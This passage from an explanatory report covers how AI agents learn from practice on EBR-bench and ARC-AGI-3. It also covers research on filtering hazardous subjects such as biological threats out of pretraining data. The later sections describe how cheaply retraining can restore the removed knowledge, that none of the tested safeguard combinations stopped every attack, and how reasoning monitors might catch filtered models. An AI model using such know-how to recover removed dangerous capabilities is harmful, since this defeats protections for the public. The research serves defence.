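Their biggest tactical weakness was in handling *fatigue*, which is similar to damage in other games. The player's deck of cards serves as both health and a clock. When a hostile animal or an obstacle causes fatigue, cards move from the top of the deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula:

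rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + f)

Here f is the average fatigue per round, and 24 is the number of cards in the deck. The 1 is presumably a card the player draws each round.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The expert gets almost twice as many rounds to achieve objectives as the models do. The formula also implies that the same reduction in fatigue adds more rounds for a better player. Reducing fatigue by one point adds about 1.5 rounds a day for a random player, but about 3.7 for GPT-5.5.

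An expert first deals with threats, using few resources, and then pursues the objectives. The models often headed straight for an objective, took fatigue they could have avoided and left useful cards unplayed. The rulebook explains what fatigue does, but players usually have to work out steps such as dealing with a hostile animal before starting a mission.

The models also tried few kinds of deck. Players build a deck before each playthrough, choosing among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types. The best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. An agent with 30 games had 24 for practice, but the models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games, and in some cases all of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro hurried through its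 last four practice games to reach the games that counted.

An agent that always plays the same deck can't discover a better one, however good its notes are. Trying every deck isn't enough either, because the result of a single game depends partly on luck. The agent has to work out why a deck did badly, for example, whether it lacked cards for dealing with animals.

To test how much a lack of knowledge held the models back, the researchers gave them a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. Like the desktop agents with their tutorials, the models seemed to have trouble putting good advice into practice.

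The first guide was also part of the problem. Later in July, the researchers replaced it with one that recommended a specific deck and gave steps to follow, and scores rose more than they had with the first guide. The models could use advice better than the first experiment suggested, provided it gave exact instructions.

Letting models run code or use other harnesses made no significant difference in small additional experiments. Epoch AI concluded that the models were still fairly limited by what their training covered and thought training aimed at such games could probably improve their scores.

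### Thirteen people play the same game

The expert's score in the July results came from one person's recollection of a recent playthrough. Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play from mid-July to mid-August under conditions close to the models'. They used the same game engine through a text-based website. Each person could play up to ten games, and the last two were scored. They could finish early if they announced beforehand which two games would count. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for achieving 10 objectives and another 25% for achieving 15.

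The researchers labelled the first bonus "better than AI", which suggests that the models were falling short of it at the time. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

These people came from the researchers' own networks, and some already knew the game, so they are not a sample of ordinary beginners. Two of the 15 dropped out early, and the results exclude them. If they left because they were doing badly, the average for the remaining 13 would be a little too high.

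### GPT-6 Astra and one very strong card

Scores rose sharply in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the reports of one of the test's designers. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human player had also used this approach, but earlier models had played the card without realising its full potential.

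Epoch AI accepted the approach as legitimate but banned the card on September 22, removing it from the game and the reference materials. It wanted to measure how well a model learns the whole game instead of whether it can find one trick. In checks on several other leading models, the ban did not significantly change their scores.

A user who wanted the job done would be happy with the trick. Finding an unusually good way to do something is part of learning it, and a smelter who discovered a much easier method would not have cheated. But the perfect scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra learned the trick through practice, because the agent could look up the cards before its first game and may have recognised the card's value by reading about it.

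Since GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Epoch AI reports that they also improved within months at Slay the Spire, a much better-known card game, and its sequel, going from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. These comparisons are between successive models, so they can't show whether any one model gets better with practice.

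### How much practice helps

To measure the effect of practice, Epoch AI runs the same model with and without time to learn:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

In the shorter run, the agent is told that both games count. The formula uses the better of two games on both sides because a second try raises the score even if the player learns nothing. A model that scored either 6 or 10 with equal chance would average 8 per game, but the better of two scores would average 9.

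In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more.

The newest models may learn more consistently. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 gained, though Opus 5.5 may have improved less in the default setting.

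The comparison with people is also inexact, because researchers can't make the same people learn the game twice. Epoch AI measured how much people learned by comparing their final two games with their first two. The players knew that the first two would not count, so they might have tried less hard in those games, which would exaggerate how much they learned, but the researchers read records of the games and found no sign of this. People who already knew the game also had less to learn.

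Despite these doubts, the change since July is large. The models had the same kind of notes and summaries in both periods, and Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice. Better notes are so a plausible cause, but the comparison of long and short runs can't separate their effect from that of better exploration or better summaries.

### What the outside audit criticised

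Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits AI tests, to review the first version of EBR-bench in July. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game as a set of tasks, though they did find a software bug, which the researchers fixed in August. They were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. In their view, its setup made it harder for agents to show what they could learn. Epoch AI lists their main points and its replies:

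| Criticism or suggestion | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agents can learn only through summaries and notes, so test them without these | Agents need both just to finish a game, but comparing ten games with two gives a similar check |
| Agents leave contradictions in their notes and fill them with irrelevant anecdotes, so make them reorganise the notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability to be measured |
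| Give agents many more games | Tried 18 games, then stopped because the extra games had little effect for their cost |
| Warn agents before compaction, and time it to fall between games | Declined, because coping with compaction matters in any long task |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, because real users would probably have each company's own method |

Epoch AI agreed that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. It prefers to test them with little extra help, which is closer to the way many people would use them. This is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from a low score. A model that fails to improve might do much better if its harness made it clean up its notes. Differences between models may also come partly from the companies' compaction methods.

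The researchers have since added a version in which one agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game. They had noticed that models kept repeating the same strategies and wanted to see whether a team would explore more.

### Games with no rulebook

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model less information to start with. It is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. Agents get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games.

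ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples of how the model did this. In one game, GPT-6 Astra worked out which points on the screen rotated or lengthened parts of a mechanism. It then wrote what was in effect a short rulebook, listing the points' coordinates, the current length of each part and the order in which to change them. It used its own shorthand. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing.

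In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features switched on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. If it works out that a lever opens a door but doesn't note this, it may have to rediscover it. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long, so the model can build on its earlier work without deciding each time what will matter later.

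Something besides preserving hidden reasoning probably helps, because the score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little or no reasoning to preserve. Keeping a record of earlier moves and their results may account for much of the gain. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

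OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at one game. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the harness retained its reasoning and used compaction.

Mixing the two kinds of score can greatly exaggerate progress. One widely quoted comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, but a good part of the quoted gap came from the software around the model.

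ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but the Provider Adapter is probably a better guide to what an agent can learn in normal use, when it has its developer's own tools.

### How quickly the agent learns the rules

A program that tried enough actions at random could solve some puzzles without understanding them. ARC Prize therefore counts how many actions a player needs. It tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At maximum reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

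ARC Prize used to compare systems with the second-best human player on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player, so that one lucky run would not set the standard. The result therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than a typical successful player, but not that it outplayed the best ones.

When the model could run code, it also built tools. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Such a check could be very useful in learning a procedure, because it reveals a mistaken rule before the agent has based a long plan on it. The people in the study had no such tools, so this part of the research doesn't compare the model with them.

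Learning to smelt would be harder than learning these games in at least one way. ARC Prize notes that in ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the goals are fixed. One good experiment can therefore settle a question. But a good plan can fail because of an unlucky draw in Earthborne Rangers or damp ore in a furnace. A system also has to retain lessons for much longer in EBR-bench, through several compactions in each of ten games.

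### What remains after the last game

*Continual learning* means getting better from experience after release and keeping what was learned. Opus 5.5's five extra objectives meet only part of this definition. The model's weights don't change over the ten games, so if someone deletes the context and the notes, it loses what it learned from playing.

Keeping the notes would let another agent use them immediately, even if it ran on a different model. People can also read and correct them. But notes take up room in the context, and the agent has to open the right one at the right time. They are also a poor way to store skills that are hard to put into words, such as how tightly a robot should hold a wet can.

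Developers are improving how agents keep notes. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, the model can keep notes from one context to the next instead of repeatedly shortening a single summary. It can also search its earlier contexts for a message or test result that it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks.

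A broader test covers work as well as games. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is separate from CL-bench, has six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in all. In one, an agent fixes a series of problems in the same software project. In another, it plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy that has weaknesses. Each system does every sequence once with what it has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped after each task:

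gain = score with memory − score without memory

The researchers scale the gains so that 0 means no benefit from memory and 1 means reaching a reference ceiling. These are some of the average gains:

| Model | Earlier tasks kept in the context | With a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.241 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.036 | 0.081 |

The best systems closed about a quarter of the gap between their score without memory and the ceiling. For two of the three models, keeping earlier tasks in the context worked better than a notepad, probably because notes include only what seemed important at the time. Keeping earlier tasks becomes impractical when the history is too long for the context, as in EBR-bench.

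The more elaborate systems did not do better overall. GPT-5.4 gained 0.224 with Mem0, a separate memory system, but only 0.077 with another method, ACE. The leaderboard has no human scores yet and none of the leading models from autumn 2026, which may well learn more.

### Putting the lessons into the weights

All twelve systems on that leaderboard store what they learn as text. SEAL, a method that researchers at MIT introduced in the 2025 paper *Self-Adapting Language Models*, changes the weights instead. A model writes its own training material, and training on that material makes the change last. To learn how to write useful material, the model goes through a cycle:

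1. It reads a passage and writes several sets of study notes, for example listing facts that follow from the passage.
2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the sets of notes that produced the best copies, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages, and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone. Fine-tuning it on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it scored with notes from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

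The small gain from the passages alone suggests that a model needs a fact presented in several forms before it can use it. The reversal curse also suggests this.

In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on simple visual puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test. Its success rate was 72.5%, up from 20% before it learned to make these choices well. The researchers had picked a few puzzles that they knew a model of this size could solve with the right training, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on harder ones.

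A model that learns through SEAL can still forget what it learned earlier. When the researchers trained a model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages older knowledge because both depend on the same weights. The VPT agent in Minecraft had a similar problem. SEAL is slow, because testing each set of notes requires fine-tuning a copy of the model. It also needs questions with known answers to tell good notes from bad ones.

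In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a summary of a research seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report that adapting large models often causes catastrophic forgetting. But they also report that the main alternative, retraining from scratch whenever new data arrives, is unsustainable.

An agent can also get worse at old tasks when its weights stay fixed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually adds tools, written skills and specialist agents to a harness, then retests the main agent on tasks it could do before. Leading agents sometimes failed at tasks they had previously solved, and the largest drop, 34.7%, came from adding specialist agents. The main agent may have chosen wrongly more often because it had more options. A growing folder of notes could cause the same problem.

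## Models trained without a subject: removing knowledge from the training data

The first models to play Earthborne Rangers knew little about it because the game is obscure. Developers can also create gaps in a model's knowledge on purpose, by removing a subject from the training data. They mainly do this for hazardous subjects such as biological weapons, though researchers often test the method on harmless ones. The results show what a model can still do with a subject it couldn't learn in pretraining but may be able to read about later.

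The usual alternative is to let a model learn everything and then train it to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can often bring it out again. This is a serious problem for *open-weight* models, because anyone can download and retrain them and the developer can't recall them.

### How filtering works

Researchers usually go through four steps:

1. They define the subject and collect examples of text that belongs to it and text that doesn't.
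2. They train a classifier, a small model that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to the subject, and run it over the training data. A search for listed words can serve as a cheap first pass.
3. They delete the flagged documents or hide the flagged tokens, and train a model from scratch on the rest.
4. They compare it with a model trained on everything, using tests of the removed subject, related subjects and general ability.

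Deciding what counts as part of a subject takes judgement. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They counted virology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy.

Hiding single tokens means adding a switch to the language model's loss:

loss = − Σ mᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

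Here mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, so training never rewards the model for predicting a flagged token. In the milder version, *loss masking*, the flagged tokens stay in the context, where the model can still use them to predict later tokens. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces them.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, about 35 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In another version, they used a classifier to review the documents that the word list caught in the final stage, which lowered the share deleted in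 that stage to 4.96%. Building and running the filters added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to such threats. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and they took the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

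| Test | All data | Strong filter | With classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general scores hardly changed. But even the unfiltered model answered only 43% of the questions correctly, so it had little knowledge to lose, and the result may not carry over to models with far more.

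O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' knowledge further by adding documents with false information about the subject to the training data. This often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit remaining shortcuts in the test.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens partly because GPT-2 learned some French from scraps of it inside English pages. In their training data, a collection of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting whole documents would therefore leave in a lot of medical text and remove a lot of other text.

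They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how far filtering set them back:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

On medical text, the slowdown for the largest model was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering that replaced medical tokens with placeholders. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of the model's size. The 1.8-billion-weight model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights (1.8 billion / √30) after document filtering, and one with 22 million after token filtering.

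The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one defined a cold as a temperature below 0 °C, presumably because its training data used the word only in other contexts. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering quickly became less effective when the researchers added more errors. Flagging more text made up for this, but it also made the models worse at everything else. Filtering also has to start early, because waiting until 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

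Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones.

This seems to conflict with the translation experiments, in which removing translated sentences hurt a larger model less than a small one. Perhaps weak hints elsewhere in the text are enough for translation, but not for working out the symptoms of a disease. Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, so this remains a real possibility.

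### Training the subject back in

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, across 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this far better than earlier safeguards, which usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available, and they restored their own largest protein model's performance for under $80. Casper's claim, in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" is therefore too strong. Suitable text may be harder to obtain than the computing, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used,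 together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. For protein models, however, most of the relevant data is already public.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried to make a removed subject harder to relearn. They deleted medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted text. The table gives results for models with about a billion weights. The second column shows how much medical text a model needed in retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The third shows how much worse the model was at biology questions before this retraining, measured by its loss on the correct answers.

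| Method | Medical text needed, in tokens | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, but that was still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens in the original training. The amounts are far smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different subjects, model sizes and tests of relearning. One tested whether the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and the other tested whether it answered questions correctly.

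### When the model can read about the subject

A model trained on data filtered to remove a subject can still learn about that subject from text in its context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by taking 1,000 abstracts of papers on the removed subject and having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context.

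But the test was easy by design and covered only the last part of an agent's task. The models were given the right passage, so they didn't have to notice a gap in their knowledge, write a query or choose a page. A model that had never read about smelting might not realise that the job needed a furnace, and so might not know what to look up. The models also didn't have to follow a long procedure, which ordinary models often fail to do even when given the manual. O'Brien and colleagues did not test an agent that did its own searching, but a current frontier model would probably get much further than their small ones because it is much better at both searching and reading.

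*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that changes to training can guarantee less when a model can search online. Researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, such as limiting what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database on a sensitive subject only for trusted users. The model's skill at using supplied text then becomes an advantage, because it can help a vetted scientist without storing the knowledge in its weights.

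Another safeguard is to limit what the model will answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave some filtered models extra training that disrupts their internal processing of the subject, and these models tended not to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. None of the combinations the researchers tested stopped every attack. Companies can also monitor a model's reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect this to work better with filtered models, because a model trained without a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives the monitoring software more to detect.

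A company can control searches and check answers only while it runs the model itself. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can connect the model to any source they like. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may then add little, since its user could do the same search without it. This is a fair point when the answer is on a single page, but it is less convincing for an agent that can combine dozens of pages and carry out the steps.

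### What developers say they remove

Many developers report filtering their training data, but few give details. Anthropic describes using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. It prefers this to removing the knowledge later, which can damage other abilities. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog summary of the 2025 study by its co-developer EleutherAI, complains that no company had disclosed its filtering method, how much data it removed or how this affected the model's abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists sexual or other explicit content and sensitive personal data among the material removed, and leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for the future.

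Developers of biology models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

### What filtering costs

The case for filtering is that it takes little compute, lasts longer than most safeguards added later and has little effect on unrelated subjects. It can also make a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but not noticeably more of the other questions, probably because it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing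 general questions nearly as often as medical ones.

The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions about a third as much as it did on medical ones. Word lists are especially crude. The list in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics", and in one test only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. A filter for poisonous gases could remove part of an explanation of smelting, because a blast furnace depends on carbon monoxide.

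Discarding data may also hurt models more as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data can work best. The filters it tested were for low-quality text, so the result doesn't show whether removing a dangerous subject is worthwhile, but it suggests that even poor text can have some value.

Filtering is also less suited to changing how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after researchers removed every training image their classifier flagged as unsafe. Further training on only safe images made the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing a small set of documents can prevent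 a model from explaining a scientific procedure, which requires precise facts, but not from being rude, which doesn't.

*Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because the same methods can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Someone who filters or alters a public dataset could also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing.

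Some researchers confine a subject to one part of the model instead of deleting it from the data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, let articles labelled as biology change only a small, reserved part of the network, and set that part to zero after training. In a smaller experiment, text that the labels had missed also mostly changed the reserved part, so labelling errors did less harm than with filtering. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method kept more knowledge of those related subjects, but it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

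A developer could keep the reserved part for approved users and remove it for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also studies ways to control access to particular abilities. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The developer could make the full model by teaching the missing subject to the filtered one, which would take fairly little compute, instead of training it from scratch.
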